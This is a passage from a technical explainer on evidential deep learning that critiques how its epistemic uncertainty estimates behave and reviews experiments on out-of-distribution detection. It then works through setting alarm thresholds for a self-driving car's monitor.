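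The reference depends on the network's structure, the loss and the training algorithm, and Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as the true epistemic uncertainty. It also misses errors that all the networks share. If none of the 100 training sets contains a crane, the networks could all predict the same wrong distance.

They prove three results about how evidential losses relate to this reference:

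- For inner losses without a penalty, the loss doesn't determine the epistemic uncertainty of a NIG distribution, as explained earlier, or of a Dirichlet distribution.
- For outer losses without a penalty, a single point minimises the loss, whereas the reference has some width for any finite training set.
- For both kinds of loss with a penalty for diverging from a fixed distribution, some value of λ and some input exist for which the learned distribution differs from the reference.

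An exception to the first result is a network that predicts counts with a gamma distribution over the average rate. The inner loss then determines both parameters, but minimizing it fits them to the spread of the counts. If the number of pedestrians at a crossing varies more than a constant rate would produce, the gamma distribution stays wide however much data the engineers collect. So even when every parameter is identifiable, there may be none that measures epistemic uncertainty.

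The proof of the third result rewrites the penalty as a constraint, under which λ fixes the total epistemic uncertainty over the training points. A badly chosen total can't match the reference, but the proof doesn't rule out that a well-chosen λ could. The result also doesn't cover the evidence penalty of Amini and colleagues, which doesn't measure divergence from a fixed distribution.

### The regression experiment

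Jürgens and colleagues compared evidential regression with the reference on the cubic curve from earlier, using training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points. For the reference, they drew 100 training sets of each size and trained a mean-and-variance network on each. The evidential networks had the same single hidden layer of 32 units but four outputs instead of two, and all networks trained for 5,000 passes through the data. Jürgens and colleagues tried inner and outer losses, each with and without an entropy bonus of weight λ = 0.01.

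The evidential networks predicted the mean about as well as the reference networks, but their epistemic uncertainty did not match that of the reference networks. Under the outer loss, the distribution of μ narrowed towards a point, and the entropy bonus did not improve the match. A second experiment used 40 networks, trained from different starting weights on the same 1,000 points for up to 10,000 passes. With the outer loss and no entropy bonus, ν kept rising, as expected from the 1/ν term. With the inner loss, the outputs varied widely between runs.

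Jürgens and colleagues report these regression results as plots and give no distances from the reference. They also trained the networks with the entropy bonus instead of the evidence penalty, to make the regression and classification experiments comparable. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the likelihood term but only indirect evidence about the complete standard loss.

In a classification experiment, Jürgens and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and reference distributions. They trained a network to learn a probability between 0.5 and 0.9 from yes-or-no labels, with data on only half of the input range. The distance stayed relatively high for all six values of λ they tried, from 0 to 0.5, in regions with and without training data, so tuning λ did not solve the problem here.

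### A target that ignores the sample size

Shen and colleagues show that several of these classification losses, despite their different motivations, amount to minimising the divergence between the network's distribution and a fixed target distribution. All of them are outer losses with a penalty. For a Dirichlet distribution, the target's parameters are the prior's parameters plus 1/λ times the true class probabilities.

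Suppose an image could belong to three classes with true probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The prior is uniform, with parameters (1, 1, 1), and λ = 0.1, so 1/λ = 10. The target is then

(1 + 7, 1 + 2, 1 + 1) = (8, 3, 2)

and the parameters add up to 13. An individual image labelled with the first class pulls the network towards (11, 1, 1), which also adds up to 13. Images labelled with the second and third classes pull towards (1, 11, 1) and (1, 1, 11). Training averages these pulls according to how often each label occurs. More examples make the average more accurate, but they don't increase its sum.

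A Bayesian update adds 1 for every example instead. The next table compares the two for the class with probability 0.7, assuming the labels occur in exactly the true proportions.

| Examples of this kind | Sum, Bayesian update | Standard deviation | Sum, evidential target | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 103 | 0.045 | 13 | 0.13 |
| 10 million | 10,000,003 | 0.0001 | 13 | 0.13 |

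The designers' choice of λ therefore sets the epistemic uncertainty for familiar inputs. The target also gives the first class a probability of 8/13, or 0.62, instead of 0.7. The aleatoric estimate, which is the average entropy under the target, is 0.85, while the entropy of the true probabilities is 0.80. A smaller λ reduces both errors but raises the sum of the parameters, which would be 10,003 at λ = 0.0001.

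These figures describe the minimum of the loss for a network that can represent any target. Shen and colleagues tested what happens in practice by training several evidential classifiers on increasing amounts of image data and measuring their uncertainty on held-out images. Accuracy rose with the amount of data, but the epistemic estimate hardly changed. The same happened on artificial two-dimensional data.

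Shen and colleagues also replaced the evidential loss with a squared error that pulls the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters towards a fixed target. Networks trained this way detected unfamiliar images about as well as those trained with the evidential loss. They conclude that these methods work as detectors that learn to give familiar images a high score and happen to score other images lower. Such a detector can be useful even though its score does not reflect the amount of training data.

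### What carries over to regression

In their appendix, Shen and colleagues extend the theorem to two regression methods with outer losses, Regression Prior Networks and Natural Posterior Networks. They say the theorem does not cover the method of Amini and colleagues, and they cite Meinert and colleagues' argument that the minimum of that method's loss is degenerate.

For a NIG distribution, one can compare the methods by the value of ν that minimises each loss when the network can choose ν freely for every image:

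| Averaging | Penalty | ν at the minimum | Epistemic share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | None | Any value | Any share |
| Inner | Evidence penalty | Approaches 0 | Approaches 100% |
| Inner | Entropy bonus | 2 | 33% |
| Outer | None | Grows without limit | Approaches 0% |
| Outer | Entropy bonus, λ = 0.01 | 100 | 1% |

With the outer loss and the entropy bonus, the terms that contain ν sum to 1/(2ν) + (λ/2) log ν, which is smallest at ν = 1/λ. This is the regression counterpart of the fixed sum of 13. With the inner loss, the likelihood term stays constant when β compensates for ν. The entropy then varies with ν as log ν − (3/2) log(1 + ν), which peaks at ν = 2 for any positive λ. This value depends on a convention, since calculating the entropy over σ instead of σ² would move the peak to ν = 1.

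No value in the table depends on the number of training examples. On the cubic curve, where the noise variance is 9, the inner loss with the entropy bonus would give an epistemic variance near 3 whether the network trained on 100 or 1,000 points.

Real training runs can stop far from the minimum, and the differences in learning speed described earlier might by chance make ν rise with the amount of data. None of these studies tested this for the standard method. More data could even lower ν, since a larger data set means more weight updates in each pass and so more opportunity for the evidence penalty to reduce it. With dropout sampling, the epistemic estimate did shrink as data grew in Kendall and Gal's experiment.

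### The bootstrap remedy

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to the use of a single set of weights. Without some variation in the weights that depends on the training data, they argue, an evidential network has no meaningful distribution to learn. Their remedy produces that variation with many networks and then trains one evidential network to imitate them:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the training data.
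2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset.
3. Train one evidential network to output, for each training image, the Dirichlet distribution that best fits the 100 classifiers' predictions.

The method is named after the bootstrap, a statistical technique that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Its epistemic estimate fell steadily as the training set grew.

Only the final network runs after training, so a prediction still takes a single pass. Training takes far more computation because it involves 101 networks instead of one. Shen and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 classifiers and found that using more improved the detection of unfamiliar images, especially on the harder task with 100 classes.

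The bootstrap method improved detection only slightly on the easier task, which used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, as the familiar data. Its AUROC averaged 0.949 over four sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.943 for the best conventional evidential classifier using the same uncertainty measure. On CIFAR-100, a network that imitated an ordinary ensemble averaged 0.757, compared with 0.706 for the best conventional method. A network that imitated dropout samples averaged only 0.59, so imitating several models does not always improve detection.

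The bootstrap estimate would also need rescaling before it could support an absolute claim. Subsets that each contain 80% of the data overlap heavily, so their results vary less than results from fresh data sets would. For a simple average, the standard deviation across such subsets is half that across fresh samples of the full size. The correction for a deep network could differ.

Shen and colleagues tested the remedy only on classification, but the same steps would work for regression. The car's engineers could train 100 mean-and-variance networks and fit a NIG distribution to their 100 pairs of μ and σ². If the networks' average σ² for the foggy image were 36 and the variance of their means were 0.4, the fit would give ν ≈ 90, this time based on actual disagreement between the networks.

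The crane remains a problem because the final network learns to imitate the other 100 only on training images. Those networks might disagree strongly about the crane, but the final network never trains on that disagreement. Running all 100 in the car would reveal it, but would require the computation that evidential regression was designed to avoid.

### Replies to the criticism

If more data can remove epistemic uncertainty, an estimate that stays the same after a hundred thousand times as much data is not measuring it. This argument doesn't require a reference value for epistemic uncertainty. The comparison by Jürgens and colleagues does, so a defender of evidential methods can object that epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth. Jürgens and colleagues accept this and say that we can't expect a definitive answer about the right representation. This weakens their comparison, because an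 estimate that doesn't match one possible reference is not necessarily wrong.

Another defence, from Meinert and colleagues, is that an alarm doesn't need an exact uncertainty estimate if it only triggers a fallback. The engineers could set the threshold so that 1% of familiar images set off the alarm. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that evidential methods detect unfamiliar inputs well because the task only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty.

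Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, take this position for a model of how people click on search results. Collapse is possible even though their loss is an inner one, because it averages the likelihood of the whole data set at once, so many clicks depend on the same unknown probability. If one person clicks on a result and another doesn't, a click probability of 0.5 gives this pair of outcomes a probability of 0.25, and no spread-out distribution gives it a higher one. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis show that a single point maximises their likelihood, but defend the method as a useful heuristic, citing Meinert and colleagues. They report that it still captured uncertainty in predictions on new data.

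This defence is sound for one fixed network whose threshold the engineers have tested. It doesn't justify keeping that threshold after retraining or using the score to decide whether they have collected enough foggy images. The fixed target also limits how well the score can rank images. At the minimum of the losses that Shen and colleagues analyse, every familiar image has the same total evidence, so a scene that appeared once in training ranks level with one that appeared ten thousand times. The score could still separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but the loss does not guarantee this.

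A third reply reinterprets the estimate. In a May 2026 preprint, *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues interpret evidential classification as a generalised Bayesian update, in which one observed label adds τ = 1/λ to the parameter of its class, instead of the usual 1. Training makes the network's output approximate the prior updated with one label of this weight.

On this reading, the 13 in the three-class example is no longer an error. It is the sum of a prior worth 3 observations and one label that counts as 10. The size of the training set doesn't affect the total because the update uses only one label.

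Liu and colleagues accept that the resulting uncertainty doesn't vanish with more data. They classify it as distributional uncertainty, the middle layer in Malinin and Gales's scheme, and reserve the word "epistemic" for uncertainty about the weights. This interpretation gives the evidential losses a consistent derivation, but they concede the main criticism. Builders who adopted it could not claim that their monitor measures how much the network has left to learn.

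The experimental support for the new interpretation is mixed. Liu and colleagues show that their uncertainty measure closely follows two standard measures of distributional uncertainty, but this is expected because all three come from the same Dirichlet distribution and shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the sum of its parameters. A more informative result is that all three rose as the researchers corrupted test images more severely, while disagreement within an ensemble followed a different pattern. This suggests that the two approaches measure different things, but it doesn't show which is more useful for an alarm.

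The reformulation covers only classification. An outer regression loss with a divergence penalty would fit the same scheme, and the label would count as 1/λ observations of the mean. The standard evidential regression loss does not fit it directly, because its penalty multiplies evidence by error and doesn't correspond to any prior the designers could state in advance.

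## How well the estimate flags unfamiliar inputs

Even if its scale is unreliable, the epistemic variance could rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones. Amini and colleagues gave the first evidence that it can, using networks that estimate depth from photographs. Later researchers repeated the experiment, and one repetition casts doubt on what caused the result.

### Trained on rooms, tested on roads

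Amini and colleagues compared an evidential network with dropout sampling and a deep ensemble. They trained all three only on indoor scenes, using more than 27,000 photographs from NYU Depth v2 with a measured depth at every pixel. They then tested the networks on outdoor driving scenes from ApolloScape.

Each image's score was the entropy averaged over all its pixels. This entropy rises with the logarithm of the epistemic variance. The evidential network gave outdoor images clearly higher scores than indoor ones, and the separation was "on par" with that of the other two methods.

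Averaging entropy over the whole image works better in this test than it would in the car. An outdoor scene is unfamiliar at every pixel, but a crane on an ordinary road might cover only 2% of the image. If the epistemic standard deviation rose 20-fold on those pixels, their entropy would rise by log 20, or about 3.0, but the image's average would rise by only 0.06. To detect the crane, the car's engineers would need a separate score for each region of the image.

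The evidential network was the fastest of the three methods and about as accurate as the ensemble. The errors below are on an inverted depth scale, and they varied so much that the differences between methods mean little.

| Method | Parameters | Time per pass (s) | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 7.8 million | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| Ensemble of five | 39.2 million | 0.010 | 0.023 |
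| Dropout, five samples | 7.8 million | 0.031 | 0.031 |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 4 centimetres in 0.003 seconds and 14 centimetres in 0.010 seconds, so for a network this small, the time saved hardly affects braking. The saving in memory and computing power matters more, because the ensemble's time applies only if its five networks run in parallel.

The calibration error on indoor test images was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. This comparison is flawed because the intervals were built from the epistemic estimate alone but checked against the measured depth, which includes noise. A correct epistemic estimate should fail this test whenever the noise is substantial. In the earlier fog example, the ensemble's means had a variance of 0.4 and the noise had a variance of 36, so a 90% interval based on 0.4 alone would contain the measured distance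 only about 14% of the time.

The ensemble and dropout networks in this test had no variance output, so their intervals left out the noise. The evidential network's epistemic estimate can therefore be well calibrated only if the depth data contain little noise or the estimate includes the noise.

Amini and colleagues also compared the methods on nine small regression datasets, using published results for the ensemble and dropout. The evidential network had a lower average prediction error than the ensemble on six datasets, an equal error on two and a higher error on the other. Dropout was more accurate than the evidential network on six. The evidential network had a better negative log-likelihood than the ensemble on seven, though several differences were within the standard errors. For an evidential network, this measure is the likelihood term, which can't test how well the network separates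 noise from missing knowledge.

Rooms and roads are also easy to tell apart. Driving scenes have sky, daylight and distances many times the length of a room, so even the average colour of the upper third of the image might separate the two collections fairly well. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) cautions that an AUROC depends on the kind of shift as well as the quality of the uncertainty measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) uses a somewhat harder test, in which the unfamiliar images for a network trained on NYU Depth v2 include other indoor scenes as well as outdoor ones. The car's engineers would need an even harder test, with unfamiliar vehicles on familiar roads.

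Even the easy test has given mixed results. In *Deep Evidential Learning for Bayesian Quantile Regression* (2023), an evidential network that predicts quantiles, such as the depth that 95% of measurements fall below, separated the two collections as well as two baselines did. *Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) compared several loss functions, and the evidential loss gave the smallest separation, but the paper was promoting a competing loss.

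### Which output separated the images

Meinert and colleagues reran the depth experiment with the original scripts and changed how they calculated the uncertainty. The original epistemic standard deviation was nearly equal to the width of the Student-t distribution, which is their own proposed measure of noise. The formulas suggest why. The ratio of the epistemic standard deviation to the width is

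√(α / ((α − 1)(1 + ν)))

The evidence penalty tends to push ν towards zero, and once ν is small the ratio depends almost entirely on α. With α = 3, the ratio is 1.21 at ν = 0.02 and 1.17 at ν = 0.1. A roughly constant factor does not change the order of the images, so a monitor would raise nearly the same alarms whichever quantity it used.

The redefined epistemic measure, 1/√ν, was less useful in tests on indoor images. The tests checked whether the average error fell when the most uncertain pixels were removed, and also measured calibration. The results suggest that ν, the output meant to count observations of the mean, contributed little on its own.

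Meinert and colleagues then trained an ordinary mean-and-variance network on the same images and used its predicted standard deviation as the epistemic score. After 26,000 training steps, this score was well calibrated. After 45,000 steps, it was less well calibrated but separated indoor from outdoor images better. The results are plots for one task, so they don't establish which method is the better detector. But they do show that a network without a second-order distribution can separate the two collections, so the original test supports the evidential construction much less than it seemed to.

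Their tentative explanation is that the predicted width becomes far too large wherever the network fits poorly. If the data contain little noise, a large width then indicates missing knowledge. The indoor depth data may have little noise, but the foggy road data do not. A monitor that relied on the width would tend to rate a familiar foggy scene as more uncertain than a clear image of something new, which is the confusion that separating the two uncertainties is meant to prevent.

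The effect of training time also complicates the choice of which version of a network to keep. Amini and colleagues kept the version with the lowest error on held-out indoor images, which does not measure how well the network separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Choosing by calibration could even select a weaker detector.

A mean-and-variance network doesn't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs either. In Kendall and Gal's experiment, the average predicted variance fell slightly when a network trained on outdoor images was tested on indoor ones. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a network was trained on red wines and tested on white. The score was the amount by which the predicted variance exceeded its usual level, and its AUROC was 0.365, so the white wines tended to be scored as more familiar than the red ones. These results show that the variance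 on unfamiliar inputs can move in either direction.

### Recent comparisons

In *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) tested evidential regression in a network that replaces a computationally demanding simulation of molecules in a flowing liquid. The task has a realistic fallback because the software could return to the full simulation when the network's uncertainty is high.

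The system has two parts. An autoencoder compresses the velocity field into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the field from it, and a recurrent network predicts how that list will change at the next time step. Both trained on a Kármán vortex street, the regular pattern of swirls behind a cylinder in a current. The three unfamiliar datasets depart further and further from this:

- the same type of flow, but in regions far from those used in training, where the swirls have weakened
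- Couette flow, a steady flow between two plates in which the velocity changes linearly from one plate to the other
- random numbers in a similar range, with no physical meaning

The table gives the AUROC of the main methods, first for the autoencoder alone and then for the full system.

| System | Method | New region | Couette flow | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Ensemble of six | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
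| Autoencoder | Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Autoencoder | Evidential | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Autoencoder | Dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Full system | Ensemble | 0.541 | 0.574 | 0.720 |
| Full system | Gaussian process | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Full system | Evidential | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.999 |

In the autoencoder, the evidential method was clearly worse at flagging unfamiliar inputs than the ensemble and the Gaussian process. It gave even random numbers a lower uncertainty score than a familiar flow in about 22% of pairs. Its scores all stayed within roughly 10% of its average for familiar flows, while some ensemble scores were many times the ensemble's own average for those flows. Because the evidential scores were so close together, a small drift after deployment could push many familiar inputs across an alarm threshold.

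In the full system, the ranking changed, and the evidential method came close to perfect separation. Ebert and colleagues combined the NIG distributions from both parts of the system and suggest that accounting for the dependence between them helped. They did not test the evidential parts separately in the full system, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

The ensemble declined because its recurrent networks had all trained with the same autoencoder, but the full system paired them with different ones. The mismatched pairs performed unevenly, so the disagreement between them was a poor indicator of unfamiliar inputs. The full-system comparison therefore provides little evidence about how a properly trained ensemble would perform.

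The Gaussian process's near-perfect scores also warrant caution, because Ebert and colleagues chose its settings to maximise the separation between familiar and unfamiliar data. The car's engineers could not do this for cranes. Ebert and colleagues also adjusted the evidential network, which helped slightly. Each dataset contained only five simulation runs, so the third decimal place carries little information.

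The evidential network ran faster than the ensemble but had the largest prediction error of the five methods tested on the autoencoder. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), which builds on evidential regression, compared a single evidential network with ensembles of five ordinary networks. The ensembles were substantially more accurate on large datasets with smoothly varying targets. On a dataset of acid strengths, however, the evidential network had a lower average error than the ensemble (0.588 versus 0.692) because one of the five ensemble runs had an error of 1.21. The other four runs averaged about 0.56, slightly better than the evidential network.

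The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* treats deep ensembles as the de facto standard for calibration, accuracy and detection, but notes that their advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated. The autoencoder results are broadly consistent with this, but the full-system results show that a detail of the set-up can easily reverse the pattern.

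Recent comparisons in classification have been less favourable to evidential methods. *probly* (2026) tested detectors using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the familiar data. Evidential classifiers were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images, both those similar to the training data and those very different from it.

In *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2025) ran a test much like the fog and the crane. Their familiar data combined clear handwritten digits with ambiguous ones, and their unfamiliar data were pictures of clothing. Ideally, epistemic uncertainty would be low for clear digits, somewhat higher for ambiguous ones and highest for clothing. With the standard evidential classifier, the scores for ambiguous digits and clothing overlapped substantially, and some clear digits also scored high. Yoon and Kim had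 an interest in finding a weakness in the standard method because they designed a replacement for it. Their test is still more informative for a monitor than one without noisy familiar images, because a score that only responded to noise could do well on clear digits and clothing but would fail when ambiguous digits were included.

### Why an unfamiliar input can score as familiar

The network converts an image into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer computes γ, ν, α and β from them. If an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one, it gets the same prediction and the same epistemic variance.

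Suppose the car's network estimates distance from the point where a vehicle's wheels touch the road. This works for every car and lorry in the training set, so the network can fit the training data without preserving other details of the vehicle's shape in its features. A crane with its wheels in the same place as a lorry's could then produce the same features, even though its boom extends several metres in front of its wheels. The predicted distance would be wrong by that length, but ν would be as high as for the lorry.

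This loss of distinctions is called feature collapse. The loss function encourages it because features reduce the loss only if they help predict distances in the training images. Once two images have the same features, no score computed from those features can tell the images apart. An ensemble has a better chance of distinguishing them because separately trained networks may discard different details, but they can also discard the same ones.

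Feature collapse is not always harmful. A network that ignores paint colour will treat a purple van like a white one, and its distance estimate should be just as good. A score that correctly flagged the purple van as unfamiliar would cause a needless alarm. Ebert and colleagues raise a similar concern about Couette flow, which differs greatly from the training data but is simple enough that a network might still predict it well.

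Unfamiliar inputs can also receive low uncertainty scores when their features are distinctive. Besides the extrapolation problem described earlier, this can happen when an input, such as a nearly blank image, produces very weak features. The network's four outputs for these inputs stay close to the constants in the last layer. Training adjusts those constants to suit familiar images, so they need not correspond to high uncertainty.

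The Laplace approximation, another method that Ebert and colleagues tested, had a related weakness on Couette flow. This method estimates uncertainty about a few of the network's weights from the shape of the loss after training. Its AUROC on Couette flow was close to zero, so it ranked almost every Couette prediction as more familiar than the flows the network had trained on. The variance in this kind of estimate depends on the size of the features, and a smooth, simple flow may produce small features.

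*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises a more basic objection, arguing that even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not solve the detection problem. Detection requires knowing where an input came from, but epistemic uncertainty is about the correct answer for that input. With enough familiar data, a model can become certain of its answers even on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a straight line fitted to a million points between x = 0 and x = 10 has an almost exactly known slope, so the model is also nearly certain at x = 100. That certainty is misplaced if the true relationship bends at x = 20. In the paper's experiment with an approximate Bayesian network, epistemic uncertainty became less useful for detection as the amount of familiar data grew.

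### Tying evidence to the density of features

One response is to measure directly how common an image's features are in the training set. Charpentier and colleagues, who designed the Posterior Network and the Natural Posterior Network, were concerned that ordinary evidential outputs can take arbitrary values on unseen inputs. Shen and colleagues summarise the resulting formula for a classifier. For class k, the Dirichlet parameter is

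a_k = 1 + N_k · p(z | k)

Here N_k is the number of training examples in class k, z is the list of features, and p(z | k) is the estimated density of z among that class's examples. The method estimates this density with a normalising flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution to match the features. Evidence is high where training features are dense and approaches zero where they are sparse.

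For regression, the Natural Posterior Network multiplies the density by a fixed constant to get n, the number of imagined observations in the Bayesian update rule. The network supplies their average and scatter. Suppose the engineers choose a prior with ν = 1, α = 3 and β = 800, which has an epistemic variance of 400 square metres. If the features of the foggy image are common and give n = 1,000, the epistemic variance falls to about 0.04. If the crane's features are rare and give n = 0.01, the variance stays close to 400.

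This design provides some of the structure that the NeurIPS reviewer found missing from evidential regression. A probability density must add up to one over all possible features, so it can't be high everywhere. Where it is low, the output returns to a prior that the engineers chose for that purpose. However, the guarantee applies to features, not images, so if the crane has the same features as a lorry, it gets the same density and therefore the same evidence.

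Density is difficult to estimate when there are many features. With 100 independent standard Gaussian features, a typical example lies about 10 units from the centre, because the squares of their values add up to about 100. The density at the centre is e⁵⁰ times higher than at a typical example, although almost no examples lie there. An unfamiliar image whose features were all near zero would therefore get far more evidence than a typical one.

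Experimental results are mixed. Shen and colleagues found that density-based classifiers had no clear advantage over those with direct outputs, and report that density models may perform poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions. The Posterior Network was among the worst methods in *probly*. The Natural Posterior Network's usual loss also still has the fixed evidence target described earlier.

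Results for regression are somewhat more encouraging. *Density-Regression* (2024) repeated the test with rooms and roads using a different density-based method. Of the methods compared, this one had the lowest calibration error on indoor images, altered indoor images and outdoor scenes. Its depth predictions on unfamiliar data also had smaller errors than those of the Natural Posterior Network. However, the method was the paper's own, and the test used the same easy contrast between rooms and roads.

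*MOOD* (2026) covers more cases, testing detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials across 264 combinations of conditions. The detectors used the features of already trained networks, so they required no change to the loss. Detectors based on distance or density separated unfamiliar materials better when the network's prediction error had risen more. This relationship was weaker when the test included cases where the error had not risen.

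That pattern suits a monitor meant to catch bad predictions. It also means that a low AUROC can be harmless, because the network may still predict well on the unfamiliar data. The car's engineers would therefore need to measure prediction error alongside AUROC, which requires the true distances for some of the unfamiliar images. A separate feature-based detector would let them keep an ordinary mean-and-variance network for the distance and its noise.

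### Deliberately altered images

Amini and colleagues also tested their depth network on adversarial images, which are altered to cause errors. They used the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which changes each pixel by a small amount, ε, in the direction expected to increase the prediction error. As ε grew, the errors of the evidential network, the ensemble and dropout all increased.

The evidential network's uncertainty rose steadily with the size of the alterations. In an example image from the test set, the uncertain regions continued to match the regions with large depth errors. This result is useful for a monitor because the alterations reduced accuracy without replacing the whole scene, whereas the outdoor images did replace it. Amini and colleagues presented the experiment as a further test on unfamiliar inputs and did not claim a defence against attacks. The experiment does not show that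 the method is robust to perturbations aimed at the uncertainty score.

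## Turning the estimate into an alarm

To build a monitor from an uncertainty score, the car's engineers have to set a threshold, decide how to combine the scores of successive frames, and choose what the car does when the alarm goes off. Even a score that ranks images well can make a poor alarm, because unfamiliar images are rare and a low rate of false alarms can still produce far more false alarms than true ones.

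### Setting the threshold

The score could be the epistemic variance β/(ν(α − 1)), the ratio 1/√ν or the width of the Student-t distribution. None of these has a dependable scale, so engineers can't decide in advance that, for example, a variance of 4 square metres is too much. They have to run the trained network on held-out images of the kind it was trained on, then set the threshold so that only a tolerated share of these images exceeds it.

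Suppose they hold back 999 images and tolerate false alarms on 5% of familiar images. They set the threshold at the 950th smallest score. If a new image comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only the top 50 places trigger the alarm, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. This is a form of conformal calibration, which sets a threshold or an interval from the ranks of held-out scores or errors.

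The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible held-out sets. The rate for a particular threshold is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of 5% with 999 held-out images, and within about 2 points with 100. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues used 100 held-out street scenes and a 5% level in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (2022). Their score is the share of units in one layer of the network whose outputs fall outside their usual range, so it is not evidential. On 100 new images of the familiar kind, the monitor raised 3 false alarms with one layer and 6 with another.

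These calculations assume that the held-out images are independent, but 999 successive frames from one drive are not. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) addressed this in simulated driving by taking one random sample from each run for their fixed calibration set, as described in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. The car's engineers would need images from many separate drives.

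Engineers can also set the threshold using the cases the monitor must not miss. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation Based on Reinforcement Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which is about controlling an electricity network, uses the epistemic scores of held-out critical states to set the threshold low enough to send a chosen share of them to the fallback. The car's engineers could do this with lorries left out of training, but the threshold might not catch the same share of cranes.

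### Routing the fog and the crane

Suppose the threshold is 2 square metres. The table shows how the monitor would treat the two images from earlier, first with the correct split between noise and missing knowledge and then with a wrong one.

| Image | Aleatoric variance (m²) | Epistemic variance (m²) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, correct split | 36 | 0.4 | Slow down, keep a wider margin |
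| Crane, correct split | 1 | 54 | Fall back |
| Fog, ν far too low | 0.7 | 35.7 | Fall back needlessly |
| Crane with a lorry's features | 1 | 0.01 | Drive on with a wrong distance |

In fog, the wrong split does more harm than a needless fallback. If the car also uses the aleatoric variance to plan its margin, it allows for errors of about 0.8 metres when typical errors are about 6 metres. With the crane, no alarm sounds. *LM-X* (2026), which describes a robot-control model that predicts its own uncertainty, warns that low variance is meaningful only relative to the training data and does not certify a prediction. It recommends adding collision checks and an independent anomaly detector.

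Calibrating the alarm threshold can hide a wrong split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If 10% of the held-out images are foggy and all have an epistemic variance of about 36, the top 5% of scores all belong to foggy images, and the threshold rises to about 36. The overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, but an epistemic variance of 20 on a clear image of an unfamiliar vehicle no longer triggers the alarm. The engineers have to calculate the false-alarm rate separately for fog, rain, darkness and clear daylight to notice this.

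### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the car records 100,000 frames, and 100 of them show something unfamiliar. A monitor that catches 95% of the unfamiliar frames and gives false alarms on 5% of the others raises 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.9% of its alarms are true. At ten frames per second, the recording covers less than three hours of driving, with a false alarm every two seconds on average.

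Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more unfamiliar frames. The next table assumes that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar frames follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the rates above.

| False-alarm rate | Unfamiliar frames caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83 | 999 | 7.7% |
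| 0.1% | 58 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 33 | 10 | 77% |

The AUROC is 0.99 in every row because only the threshold changes. A monitor can therefore achieve an excellent benchmark result and still be one that no driver would tolerate. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists alert overload as one way monitors fail.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. Saving 5,090 images for labelling takes few resources, and about one in 54 would show something unfamiliar, compared with one in 1,000 for images picked at random. Braking that many times would be dangerous, so the engineers could use a low threshold for saving images and a much higher one for intervening.

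Setting a higher threshold takes more calibration data. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the engineers need at least 999 independent held-out images. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest score, so a single unusual image could determine it.

### Combining frames

An unfamiliar object usually stays in view for a while, so the monitor can wait for several high scores before raising an alarm. Requiring three in a row reduces false alarms less than it would if frames were independent, because whatever produces one high score on a familiar road tends to produce more. With independent frames, it would cut a false-alarm rate of 5% to about one in 8,000. Waiting for two extra frames also delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

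Calibrating on whole drives avoids assuming that frames within a drive are independent. The engineers record the highest score in each of 99 held-out drives and use the 95th smallest of these scores as the threshold. At most 5% of new drives in familiar conditions should then contain a false alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) considers this kind of threshold for robot tasks. Its main method instead uses a threshold that changes during the task, because the scores vary and are often lowest at the start. A threshold for whole drives has to be above nearly every score in thousands of frames, so it will miss more unfamiliar objects than a threshold for single frames.

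The same robot monitor raises an alarm only when two scores are both high, one for unfamiliar observations and one for uncertainty in the robot's planned actions. If two such signals each had the 95% and 5% rates from earlier and made independent errors, requiring both would leave about 90 true alarms and 250 false ones, so about 27% of the alarms would be true. Requiring two scores computed from the same features would help much less, since features that make a crane look like a lorry would cause errors in both.

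### Defining the fallback

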